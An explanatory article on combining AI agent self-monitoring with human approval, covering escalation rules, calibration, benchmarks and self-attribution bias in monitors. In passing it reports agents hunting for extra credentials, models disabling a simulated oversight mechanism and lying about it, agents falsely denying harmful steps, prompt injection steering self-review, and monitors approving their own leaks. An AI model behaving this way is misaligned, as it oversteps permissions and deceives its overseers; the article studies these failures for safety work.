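# Agent self-monitoring combined with human intervention as a safeguard for autonomous AI systems

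## What are self-monitoring and human intervention, and why combine them?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools such as a command line, a web browser or an email account. Self-monitoring means any check in which the agent assesses or reports on its own actions, uncertainty or mistakes. Human intervention means that a person with authority over the system approves, stops or reverses what the agent does. Many agent products use both because each has a weakness. People cannot read everything an agent does as fast as it acts, and the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found no combination of methods that makes AI systems reliable enough for critical domains.

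An agent acts through tool calls, which are requests such as "run this command" or "send this message" that the surrounding software carries out. A program or a person can inspect each action in the short interval between the request and its execution, and most safeguards in this field operate at that point. These safeguards matter more for agents than for chatbots. A chatbot's wrong answer usually does damage only after someone has read it, believed it and acted on it, whereas an agent's wrong action takes effect directly. Bengio and colleagues expect agent failures to do more harm because this gives people fewer chances to step in. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) lists possible failures, including silently deleted files, unauthorised payments and private data made public.

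Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the company's own coding agent, describes a case that illustrates the problem. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches". A branch is a separate line of work within a software project, and programmers keep branches both on their own machines and on a server that the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the server, wrote a pattern to match the ones it took to be old, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

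Four parties could have prevented or limited the damage. The agent could have checked the command before sending it, noticed that "old" was vague and that other people use the server, and asked the user. A separate monitor (a model or program outside the agent's conversation) could have compared the command with the user's words and blocked it. The user could have rejected the command at an approval prompt. The administrator, who is responsible for the system and sets its permissions, could have given the agent an account that cannot delete anything on the server long beforehand, or withdrawn the agent's access and restored the branches afterward.

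### In the loop and on the loop

A human in the loop must approve an action before the agent takes it, while a human on the loop watches the agent work and can step in.

The "loop" in "human in the loop" comes from control engineering, where a machine measures something, adjusts it and measures again. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase in a 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, which sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. Several fields then adapted it. Mitchell and colleagues distinguish an aviation lineage, in which the person is there to prevent unintended harm, from a weapons lineage, in which the person authorises consequential acts. In machine learning, the person supplies feedback from which the model learns. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the example of a learning system that repeatedly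 selects the examples it is least certain about for an annotator to label. This is a forerunner of the agent that asks for help when it is unsure.

The clearest early definitions came from weapons policy. *Losing Humanity* (Human Rights Watch, 2012) divided robotic weapons into three classes: those that use force only on a human command, those that select and attack targets under an operator who can override them, and those that need no human input. By 2020, the argument for faster decisions had gained support. DiNapoli cites General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then commander of North American air defence, who told a Senate committee that the military had to move from "in" to "on" the loop to decide "at the speed of relevance". Civilian users of AI seem to be making a similar shift. Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed that a human in the loop is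 today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, wanted people in the loop at the start, with control released gradually as confidence grew.

On an older scale of automation, a computer that acts only after a person approves sits just one level below a computer that gives the person a limited time to veto. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between those two levels. If the person has gone to lunch, an agent that needs approval leaves the branches in place until the person returns, but an agent that only has to wait out a veto window deletes them on schedule.

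Baum and Laux also distinguish three ways of being on the loop by when the person acts. A person can watch live and interrupt, review logs afterwards and correct future behaviour, or set limits in advance and revise them with experience. The administrator who denied the agent permission to delete would be setting limits in advance.

Describing someone as "in the loop" or "on the loop" doesn't settle whether they are in control. DiNapoli would drop this vocabulary for military AI, partly because the answer depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but on the loop if it is keeping a distance from the vehicle ahead. Likewise, a user who confirms each command is in the loop when the agent deletes the branches, while a user who approved "all branch commands" an hour earlier is on the loop at best. It therefore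 helps to apply the terms to a particular action rather than to the whole system. The quality of the oversight also matters. Human Rights Watch counted a weapon as fully autonomous if its operator's supervision was too limited to be meaningful. Baum and Laux similarly point out that someone who clicks "approve" at a gate without exercising judgement is in the loop but oversees nothing.

### The user and the administrator

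Both phrases also leave unclear which human they mean. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes oversight as supervision by at least one person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operations or effects. In everyday use of agents, that authority is split between the user, who gives the agent its task and often answers its approval prompts, and the administrator, who sets the permissions, can stop the agent and can undo its work. One person may fill both roles on a personal laptop, but in a company they are usually different people, and the user may be unable to restore a branch on the shared server.

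Users can have a conflict of interest when they oversee their own agents. Mitchell and colleagues point out that agent products give the same person the jobs of pursuing a goal with the agent and policing it, and they recommend an overseer who does not benefit when the agent's output is approved. A user who wants the branches gone before a meeting, for example, has a reason to approve their deletion. Baum and Laux accept that sometimes nobody else on the spot could plausibly oversee the agent, and suggest adding a second, structurally independent person who reviews patterns across many decisions. An administrator can fill that role, and may have legal duties to do so, but usually lacks the user's knowledge of what the request meant.

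### Notice, decide, deliver, repair

Any safeguard of this kind has four steps. A person or a system must detect that an action may be dangerous. Someone must decide whether the action should go ahead. The decision must reach the agent in time to affect what it does. If the decision comes too late or is wrong, someone must repair the damage.

Noticing that an action is dangerous is easy to confuse with deciding whether to allow it. When Anthropic examined dangerous actions that its separate monitor had let through, the monitor had in most cases identified the danger correctly but mistaken something the user had said for consent to the action. In the branch case, any competent monitor can detect that the command deletes shared work, but asking the user may be the only way to find out whether they wanted that.

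Gates and switches differ in how quickly a person must respond. A gate holds the action until the answer arrives, so a slow answer only delays it. A switch works only if the person acts faster than the machine. Baum and Laux give the example of a car that brakes automatically in an emergency. No driver can correct the braking in the moment, though a person could adjust its sensitivity beforehand. Deleting branches can be similarly fast. The command may finish before an observer has read it, so watching that action live is in practice the same as reading a log.

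How much an organisation can repair depends on what the agent did. Anthropic treats the branch deletion as irreversible. An administrator could still recover the work if a backup or a colleague's machine held a copy, but no backup can undo an email to a customer or a password leak. An organisation relies more on the earlier steps when it can repair less of the damage.

### Two kinds of error

Anthropic and most researchers in the field measure a check's two kinds of error separately. The false negative rate is the share of dangerous actions that the check lets through, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it blocks or flags.

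If an agent makes 10 dangerous and 90 harmless tool calls, a check that stops 8 of the dangerous ones misses 2 of 10, a false negative rate of 20%. If it also stops 9 of the 90 harmless ones, its false positive rate is 10%. Because the two rates have different denominators, a check can do very well on one and badly on the other. A check that blocked every call would have a false negative rate of zero, but it would make the agent useless. Even in less extreme cases, making a check stricter tends to reduce the number of dangerous calls it misses and increase the number of harmless calls it stops.

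The work a check creates for people depends on how rare dangerous calls are, as well as on the check's rates. Suppose the same check examines 1,000 tool calls, and again only 10 are dangerous. It still catches 8, but it now also stops 99 of the 990 harmless calls, so a person who reviews all 107 stops finds a real problem about once in thirteen. This case is more realistic because dangerous actions are rare in ordinary use. Such frequent false alarms are one source of approval fatigue, the loss of attention that follows when a person must answer many prompts.

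### Why an agent takes a dangerous action

Anthropic gives four causes. They matter here because some of them damage the agent's check on itself along with the action.

The first is excess initiative, where the agent understands the goal and tries to help but goes further than the user would allow. In one of the company's examples, an agent met a login error and began searching configuration files for other credentials it could use. Self-monitoring is most likely to work in these cases because the agent has the facts it needs to catch the problem. But the agent has already treated the step as reasonable problem-solving, and if it checks the step using the same reading of the request, it will tend to approve it.

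The second cause is honest mistakes. For example, an agent may mistake a shared branch for its own. When it checks its planned action, it relies on the same false belief and approves the action, unless it looks at the evidence again, such as by querying the server to see who last changed the branch.

Prompt injection harms self-monitoring more directly. In a prompt injection, instructions hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, redirect it from the user's task. If the agent reviews its action within the same conversation, those instructions are still there and can steer the review too. A separate monitor can be kept from seeing them. Anthropic shows its monitor only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, leaving out the material the agent has read and the agent's own commentary.

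The last cause is a model that pursues a goal of its own. Here the agent's report on itself is least reliable, since the same goal that produced the action may shape the report. When Anthropic introduced the monitor, it wrote that it did not see this in practice. But Bengio and colleagues describe laboratory experiments in which models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done. The conditions were artificial, so the experiments are weak evidence of how often an ordinary agent would behave this way, but they do show that a check which consists of asking the agent can fail completely.

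### What each side adds, and what both may miss

Self-monitoring and human intervention are worth combining because agents and people have different strengths. The agent is present at every step, works at machine speed and has just read the relevant files. The person has the authority to say what the request meant, and may know things that aren't in any file, such as that a colleague on leave still needs a branch nobody has touched for months. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026) describes a system in which agents take most routine decisions and people deal with exceptions, high-risk cases and matters of context. Bengio and colleagues call the general strategy defence-in-depth, which they define as several layers of independent safeguards, so that if one fails, others remain.

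How much protection a person adds depends on whether their misses are independent of the agent's. Suppose an agent's self-check misses 20 of 100 dangerous actions, and a person also misses one in five. If both examine every action, either can block it, and their misses are independent, 4 get through. If the person misses exactly the ones the agent misses, 20 get through, and the person has added no protection.

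How the two safeguards are connected also matters. Many designs use escalation, in which the agent or a monitor passes a decision to a person only when it detects a problem. The person then never sees the 20 actions that the self-check missed, and wrongly approves 16 of the 80 that do arrive, so 36 get through in total. That is worse than letting the self-check block all 80 by itself. In return, the organisation gets a person who can release harmless actions that the check stopped by mistake. This may well be worth having, but it makes the system more useful, not safer. To catch the 20, somebody has to look at actions the agent did not flag.

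There are reasons to expect the agent and its human overseer to miss some of the same problems. Models show self-attribution bias, which means they tend to rate an action as safer when the conversation presents it as their own. Baum and Laux warn that an overseer's judgement can come to depend on the system it is meant to correct, as when a clinician who has long worked with an early-warning system picks up the system's way of assessing risk. Mitchell and colleagues argue that supervising agents also erodes the skills that supervision needs. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for taking over when it fails.

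The overlap can also begin with a single approval prompt. If the prompt reads "delete 14 stale branches", the user is judging the agent's description of the branches, including its mistaken claim that they are stale. A prompt that showed each branch's owner and last change date, taken directly from the server, would give the user a chance to notice the mistake.

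## How does an agent monitor itself and decide when to ask a person?

An agent can check its work before it starts acting, when it has a particular action ready, partway through the task, or after it finishes. The timing affects what the check can produce, who can use the result, and whether anyone can still prevent harm.

### Checks before, during and after an action

Before acting, an agent can estimate how likely it is to get the task right. The estimate is a number, or a short list of options with a number beside each. The surrounding software usually compares it with a threshold to decide whether to involve a person. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports such estimates for 100 programming tasks. A model read the task description and the project's files, without running or changing anything, and gave the probability that an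 agent built on the same model would succeed. A user could consider that figure when deciding whether to give the agent the task.

After preparing a tool call, the agent can check it against the request. In the branch example, it would consider at this point whether "clean up old branches" covers the shared server. The agent then decides whether to run the call, change it, drop it or refer it to a person. This decision goes to the program that carries out the agent's tool calls, and the user learns of it only if that program shows a prompt.

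This review matters because few destructive tools have their own confirmation step, so any check usually has to come from the agent or the program that runs it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) surveyed tools that agents reach through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting agents to outside services. It counted a tool as destructive if some call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands. An estimated 90% of destructive tools (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%) had no confirmation step on the server that provides them. This includes about 20% that were labeled as destructive and 70% that had no such label.

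When an agent stops midway, it asks the user a question in ordinary words. Some gaps in a task become visible only after work has begun. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, planted gaps in database tasks and counted how many an agent asked about. Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% when it could explore the database, but 11% when it had only the written task. An agent that asks all its questions at the start will therefore miss many of the ones that matter.

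General doubt seems to be a poor reason for an agent to stop. Kaddour and colleagues also asked the agents to estimate their chance of success 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through each task. Confidence fell in 71% of GPT-5.2-Codex's runs and 97% of Claude Opus 4.5's, but it fell about as much in runs that succeeded as in runs that failed.

After a task, the agent can report what it did and how sure it is that the work is correct. The user normally reads this report first, and a reviewer or administrator may use it to choose what to inspect or undo. Kaddour and colleagues had a fresh copy of GPT-5.2-Codex, which is strictly a separate monitor, assess finished code. It estimated a 73% chance of success on average, but only 35% of the attempts had succeeded. An organisation that accepted high-scoring work without reading it would let through many failures.

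An agent's report can also mislead the user about what it did. In *AgentAbstain*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) placed agents in simulated workplaces and gave them some tasks that they should have refused or queried. In 2.6% of those runs, the agent took the harmful step and then claimed that it hadn't. In another 17.8%, it stopped without explaining why, which did no damage but gave the user nothing to act on. Several models cancelled a flight before noticing that the rebooking instructions contradicted each other. Developers have begun to train models to confess their misconduct, but even an honest report after the fact would not have prevented that cancellation.

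### A rule for asking

Whether an agent should ask a person before taking an action depends on four quantities: the chance *p* that the action causes harm, the loss *L* if it does, the chance *h* that the person catches the problem when asked, and the loss *c* from asking.

If the agent acts without asking, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. If it asks, the organisation pays *c* every time, and still suffers the loss whenever the action is harmful and the person misses it, which costs *p* × (1 − *h*) × *L* on average. Asking is cheaper when

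*c* + *p*(1 − *h*)*L* < *pL*, which simplifies to ***p* × *h* × *L* > *c***.

Suppose an action has a 0.002 chance of causing a 10,000 dollar loss, and asking a person about it costs 5 dollars of their time. If the person always catches the problem, asking prevents an average loss of 20 dollars, so the agent should ask. If the person catches only 13.6% of problems, asking prevents an average loss of just 2.72 dollars, so the agent should not ask. Approval fatigue could make the rate that low. Asking is worthwhile when the chance of harm is above 0.0005 with the perfect reviewer, or above about 0.0037 with the weak one.

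The action is equally dangerous in both cases. If asking the weak reviewer is pointless, the organisation still faces an expected loss of 20 dollars each time the agent goes ahead. It may do better to raise *h* with a more informative prompt, lower *L* by keeping backups, or forbid the action.

This rule is a simple case of a more general one. In *Value of Information* (2026), an agent works out how much the possible answers to a question would improve its decision on average, and asks only if that improvement outweighs the drawbacks of asking. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) notes that, as a consequence, a question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permitted actions, or the value of its later actions. For example, if a user approves every prompt, *h* is zero, and no combination of *p* and *L* makes another prompt worthwhile.

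*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule with *h* set to 1, because it treats the person's decision as correct. An agent should then escalate when its confidence falls below 1 − *c*/*L*. With the figures above, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.95% confident. An agent facing a 0.002 chance of harm is 99.8% confident, so it should ask, but if it reports confidence in whole percentages, both its confidence and the threshold round to 100%. Rare but expensive harms therefore require much finer confidence estimates than whole percentages.

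*When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) divides the cost *c* into the interruption when a question arrives, the time the person spends answering, and the delay to the task. An agent with other work to do can reduce the delay by asking early and carrying on while it waits. It can also search for the answer itself, though each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the answer is in the company's records, and that a search finds it half the time if it is there. The first search has a 25% chance of success. If it fails, the second has a 17% chance, and if that also fails, the third has a 10% chance.

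When several agents share one person, a question from one agent also delays the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no policy that considers each agent's situation separately is optimal in general. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) describes a simpler safeguard against asking too often, in which the penalty for interrupting is high just after the robot asks something and then falls steadily to a minimum.

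By default, different models apply different versions of the rule. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, told them how accurate a simple predictor was in similar cases, and asked whether they would act or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the predictor's accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, a smaller model from the same family, did so at 91%. A company that replaced one model with the other would therefore change how much work reached its staff, even if it kept the same policies.

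When the researchers told Qwen3.5-9B that a wrong answer carried four times the penalty of escalating, its share of correct decisions rose only from 62.0% to 63.9%. The share rose to 78.8% when they also let it reason at length. After they trained it on worked examples of the penalty calculation, it made almost no errors. But when they withheld the prediction's stated accuracy from the trained model, it invented a figure and its score fell to about 84%. Models can evidently learn the arithmetic, but they still need a trustworthy value of *p*.

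Agents also seem to give little weight to *L*. Under the rule, they should be more cautious where they could do damage. But in tests by Liu and colleagues, agents correctly held back in 58.5% of the tasks that would have changed something, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and in 61.8% of the tasks that only required information.

### Setting the threshold with conformal prediction

An agent that reports 80% confidence may be right much less than 80% of the time. Conformal prediction is a statistical method that accounts for this. It uses the confidence the model gave to the right answer in past cases to set a threshold for new ones.

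*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit et al., 2023) applied it to robots that plan with a language model. For example, someone tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, and one is metal. The model writes several possible next steps, the system adds "an option not listed here", and the model assigns a confidence to each option.

To set the threshold, the designers start with calibration cases, which are example situations where they know the right option. They score each case as 1 minus the model's confidence in the right option, then sort the *N* scores from smallest to largest. For a target error rate of *ε*, the threshold is the score at position (*N* + 1)(1 − *ε*), rounded up. With 99 cases and a 10% target, the position is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.

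Suppose the 90th score is 0.70. In a new case, the agent keeps every option in which it has at least 0.30 confidence. If exactly one option remains, it goes ahead with that option. Otherwise, it asks the person to choose. For example, an agent with 0.50 confidence in deleting only the user's own branches and 0.35 in deleting the server's as well would keep both options and ask. With confidences of 0.85 and 0.10, it would delete only the user's own branches without asking.

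The 90th score works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the 99 calibration cases, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all of them are ranked together. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no higher than the 90th calibration score, in which case the agent keeps the right option. This holds even if the model's confidence figures are poor, but the agent then keeps more options and asks a person more often.

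This argument fails for tasks with many steps, because each action changes the situations that follow. Ren and colleagues therefore calibrated on whole sequences, scoring each by the step where the model had the least confidence in the right option. In their experiments, the method needed 10–24% less human help than the alternatives.

The guarantee depends on new cases resembling the calibration cases. That may be reasonable for a robot in one kitchen, but an agent's work changes whenever it gains a tool or a new group of users, and an attacker who writes a prompt injection tries to create a case that nobody calibrated for. The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly, which again sets *h* to 1. It covers only the average, so an agent could meet a 10% target while making all its errors on the most dangerous requests. *From Debate to Decision* (2026), which uses the method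 to decide when a group of deliberating models should defer to a person, offers no guarantee for individual cases or subgroups and calls for monitoring to detect changed conditions.

*CORA* (2026) applies a related method to agents that operate mobile phones. A separate safety component assesses each action before it runs. The designers calibrate this component to a target rate of harmful actions that get through, which is closer to what an administrator cares about than the rate of wrong choices. The system met its target on held-back test data. This is encouraging, but held-back data usually resembles the calibration data, so the result is weaker evidence of how the system would handle an unfamiliar app or a new kind of attack.

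Conformal prediction also does not determine which error rate to aim for. If every error cost 10,000 dollars, a 10% error rate would mean an average loss of 1,000 dollars per case. A lower target of one error in 2,000 would need at least 1,999 calibration cases. With fewer, the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list, so the agent has to keep every option and ask every time.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

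Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed ordinary use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, across about 500,000 sessions. The agent asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. People also interrupted it more as tasks became harder, but the increase was smaller, and Anthropic described it in a later post as slight. On complex tasks, the agent stopped itself more often than people stopped it.

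The most common reason for these stops was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35%). Other reasons were to gather diagnostic information or test results (21%), to clarify a vague or incomplete request (13%), to ask for missing credentials or access (12%), and to get approval before taking an action (11%). The two reasons that apply to the branch deletion, a vague request and a need for approval, account for 24% of the stops. Most of the other stops seem to have been intended to get the work done rather than to prevent harm.

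Anthropic used Claude to classify the reasons, and privacy rules prevented its staff from checking the underlying conversations by hand. The figures also describe a single product that people use mostly for software. Some stops may result more from the product's design than from the model's judgement. In Plan Mode, for instance, Claude Code presents its whole plan for approval before starting. Training also plays a part, because Anthropic puts Claude in ambiguous situations and reinforces the choice to pause.

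Anthropic takes the doubling as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions. How often an agent asks doesn't show whether it asks at the right times. If 20 of 100 tasks contain a gap that only the user can fill, an agent that asks in exactly those 20 has the same 20% rate as one that asks in 20 tasks picked at random, though the second asks in only about 4 of the tasks that need it. To tell the two agents apart, a researcher has to know which tasks needed a question, and usage logs don't record that. A rise in questions with task difficulty is also ambiguous, since a harder task may simply offer more points at which to stop.

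### Tests of whether agents ask at the right moments

Several groups have built tasks in which they know in advance when the agent should ask a person. *SteerBench-Work* (2026) argues that such a test must count both the times the agent failed to ask and the times it asked unnecessarily.

HiL-Bench tests whether agents ask for help when they need it, using 300 software and database tasks. Trinh and colleagues removed or obscured three to five pieces of information in each task, such as the number of seconds that counts as a "quick" pit stop, and gave the agent a tool for asking a simulated person. That person answered only questions about one of these gaps. They measured recall, the share of gaps that the agent resolved by asking, and precision, the share of its questions that were relevant. An agent that asked 50 questions to resolve four gaps out of five would have a recall of 80% but a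 precision of only 8%.

| Task and model | Recall | Precision | Passed with full information | Passed when it had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database: Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.2% | 54.3% | 90.7% | 39.3% |
| Database: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 59.2% | 35.6% | 88.7% | 35.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.4 | 22.7% | 54.3% | 86.0% | 17.3% |
| Database: GPT-5.3-Codex | 14.0% | 55.3% | 86.0% | 5.3% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.6% | 26.3% | 69.1% | 9.4% |
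| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.2% | 47.5% | 84.7% | 5.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 27.0% | 52.3% | 67.3% | 1.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 23.5% | 56.5% | 67.3% | 2.0% |

The pass rates probably exaggerate the everyday problem, because the researchers chose tasks that models almost never passed without asking, and an agent had to resolve every gap to pass. Recall and precision are more informative. On software tasks, all four models missed more than 60% of the gaps, and in most cases roughly half or more of their questions were irrelevant.

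Noticing a gap and asking about it turned out to be separate skills. In 45% of the Claude failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, the model had written in its reasoning that it was stuck and then submitted its work anyway. Better uncertainty estimates alone would not fix these failures.

Liu and colleagues tested restraint more broadly, counting refusals as well as questions. They wrote 263 pairs of tasks in which a single detail separated a task the agent should complete from one it should not. In one example, a file's record gave its version as 2024, but the official registry listed 2025. An agent that always acted or always held back would get no pair right, since both tasks had to be handled correctly, and one that chose at random would get at most 25% right. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5% of the pairs right. On average, the models completed 80.6%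 of the tasks they should have completed, but held back on only 59.1% of those they should not. In tasks where the warning sign emerged during the work, 74% of the failures involved an agent that had seen the sign in a tool's output and carried on.

An agent can ask a relevant question too late for the answer to help. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) tested this by removing information from tasks and supplying it at fixed points, whether or not the agent had asked. On one set of tool-use tasks, agents that never learned the missing goal succeeded at least once in three attempts 40% of the time. This rose to 78% when they learned it a tenth of the way through, but only to 50% when they learned it three-tenths of the way through, and by seven-tenths it no longer helped. Information about which data to use remained somewhat useful until about halfway, but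 could do harm after that. Agents that received it nine-tenths of the way through succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 33% for agents that never received it. Some of these groups were small, so the pattern is more reliable than the exact figures.

The researchers then recorded when models asked questions unprompted in 300 sessions of simulated office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, but its first question came on average 43% of the way through, which is far too late for questions about the goal. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, at about the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked.

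A coding agent can test whether the answer to a question would change what its program does, rather than rely on the model's own sense of doubt. In *CONTRA* (2026), the agent writes programs under different possible answers and runs them. It asks the question only if the programs behave differently, much as the value-of-information rule would require. With the same underlying model, this method found more of the necessary questions than Claude Code or OpenHands, another coding agent. It suits code that the agent can safely run more than once, but not actions like bank transfers, where the agent can't try out different versions first.

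Training can also help. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, for each question that addressed a gap in the request and penalised it for each irrelevant one. Its recall, precision and pass rate all improved, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. However, the reward depended on a list of gaps the researchers had planted, and no such list exists for real users' requests.

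## Can an agent judge its own actions accurately?

The rule for when to ask a person depends on *p*, the chance that an action causes harm. In many designs the agent estimates *p* itself, and its estimate can be wrong for three reasons.

The agent may lack the knowledge to see the error. In the branch example, perhaps nothing it has read shows that a colleague still needs one of the branches. The agent may also have all the facts but be biased towards its own work, and so approve a command it would have questioned from someone else. Or the input that misled the agent when it acted, such as a prompt injection or an outdated file, may mislead it again when it checks the action.

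In all three cases the agent approves a bad command, so an administrator can't easily tell the cases apart by reading the logs. A common remedy is to review the action in a fresh context, a new conversation that leaves out the work leading up to it, but this helps with only some of these failures.

### Self-attribution bias

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, isolated the bias by holding the action fixed and changing where it appeared. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in three arrangements:

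- In a fresh context, the model saw the action in a new conversation, inside a user's message that named no author.
- In the same turn, the model produced the action and rated it within a single reply.
- In a later turn, the action stood in the conversation as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating.

In the programming tasks, models wrote patches (sets of changes to code) for real bug reports, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. In another version, the researchers planted comments in the project's files, written to look like notes from its maintainers, that called for insecure code. They kept only the patches that followed these comments, then asked the models how risky each patch was and whether to approve it. In the computer-use tasks, models dealt with phishing emails and malware pop-ups, or handled a company's email under threat of replacement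 and could forward confidential documents to outsiders.

The researchers used AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from faulty ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, with ties counting as half. For example, if a model rates three correct patches 9, 8 and 6, and two faulty ones 7 and 3, the correct patch has the higher rating in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

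A faulty patch outranked a correct one in roughly 1 pair in 100 when the model judged the patches in a fresh context (AUROC 0.99). When the patches appeared as the model's own work, this rose to roughly 11 pairs in 100 in the same turn (0.89) and 8 in a later turn (0.92). AUROC depends only on the order of the ratings, so adding two points to every rating of the model's own work would not have lowered it. The drop means that models raised their ratings of faulty patches more than their ratings of correct ones, which is especially bad for a safety check.

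In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed the planted instructions when the patch appeared as their own. Some risk ratings in the email tasks reversed completely. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a real leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. If a company's software referred every action rated 7 or above to a person, that person would have seen the leak only when the model rated it in a fresh context. Such reversals were rare, but reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

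*Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the research, shows that models rate an action as less risky after taking it, even if they did not choose it. After the researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

Telling a model that it wrote something has little effect on how the model rates it. In fresh contexts, Khullar and colleagues attributed the same insecure patches to the model itself, to another model or to nobody, and a given model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point on a ten-point scale. Ratings shifted substantially only when the patch appeared in the conversation as the model's own earlier output. Rewording the question is therefore unlikely to remove the bias.

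Extra reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias either. When the researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the security risk of code, the bias weakened with longer reasoning in some cases but showed no consistent change overall. They suggest that it weakened because a long stretch of reasoning makes the action look less like something the model has just produced.

### Why ordinary tests can miss it

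Developers usually test a model as a monitor by having it rate a fixed set of actions labeled safe or dangerous, most of them produced by another model or a person. Khullar and colleagues found that this kind of test often conceals a model's bias in rating its own actions. When a model rated another model's patches, the AUROC was 0.99 even if the patches appeared in the conversation as the rater's own replies. The bias was strongest when a model rated actions it had actually generated.

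This matters in practice because developers use such tests to set thresholds. Suppose a developer finds that blocking every patch a monitor rates below 6 catches 95% of faulty patches. If the agent then reviews its own patches and gives many of the faulty ones a 7, the same threshold catches far fewer, and the developer could not have known this from the original test.

The comparison also helps to rule out the possibility that asking about an earlier reply simply makes models more lenient overall. If it did, they should have been more lenient with patches they hadn't written as well, and in the programming tasks they mostly weren't. The pattern was less clear in the phishing tasks, where ratings shifted even though the rating model had not generated the actions.

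To counter this bias, Khullar and colleagues propose copying the action and the record of what led to it into a new context and asking for the judgement there. This takes more computation than asking a follow-up question in the same conversation, where the model can reuse earlier computation. They acknowledge that their tasks and prompts were simple, and they had few cases in which a model took a seriously harmful action without being set up to do so. They also did not study long sessions with many turns, so the size of the bias after a coding agent has worked for hours is unknown.

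### Errors that models correct only in other people's work

A related experiment shows more directly that a model can know how to fix an error and still fail to do so. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted the same mistake in two places. In one version, the user's message contained the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. In the other, the claim was already in the model's own reply, which the model could then continue. A model that corrects the user's message but not its own reply evidently knows the answer.

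Tsui calls this the self-correction blind spot, and calculates it as 1 minus the ratio of the model's accuracy when the error is in its own reply to its accuracy when the error is in the user's message. If a model recovers from 80 of 100 errors in the user's message but only 28 when the same 100 errors are in its own reply, its blind spot is 1 − 28/80, or 65%. The average across 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering was 64.5%.

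Training data seems to be the cause. Most example conversations that developers use to train such models contain polished answers, and hardly any show the writer making a mistake, noticing it and correcting it. When Tsui trained one small model on 5,306 examples that included such corrections, its blind spot shrank by 76%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training.

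Reasoning models, whose training includes many such corrections, had little or no blind spot. The two experiments tested different tasks, which may explain why reasoning models did well here even though reasoning doesn't reliably reduce self-attribution bias. Tsui's models could revise an unfinished answer to a problem, mostly in arithmetic, while Khullar and colleagues' models had to judge an action they had already completed. A model that tends to correct mistakes as it works may still not judge its finished work fairly.

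The 64.5% is also weak evidence of how often agents overlook their own mistakes in practice, since Tsui planted the errors. When Tsui moved mistakes that models had really made and left uncorrected into a user's message, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Tsui treats this as a lower bound on the share that a model had the knowledge to catch. The rest are ambiguous, but many probably reflect missing knowledge, and moving those into a user's message doesn't help the model catch them.

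### Can agents predict their own success?

An agent can also judge its work by estimating the chance that it will succeed, or has succeeded, at a task. The agent is calibrated if these estimates match how often it succeeds, so that it succeeds at about 80 of every 100 tasks it rates at 80%. It discriminates well, as measured by AUROC, if it gives higher estimates to tasks where it succeeds than to tasks where it fails.

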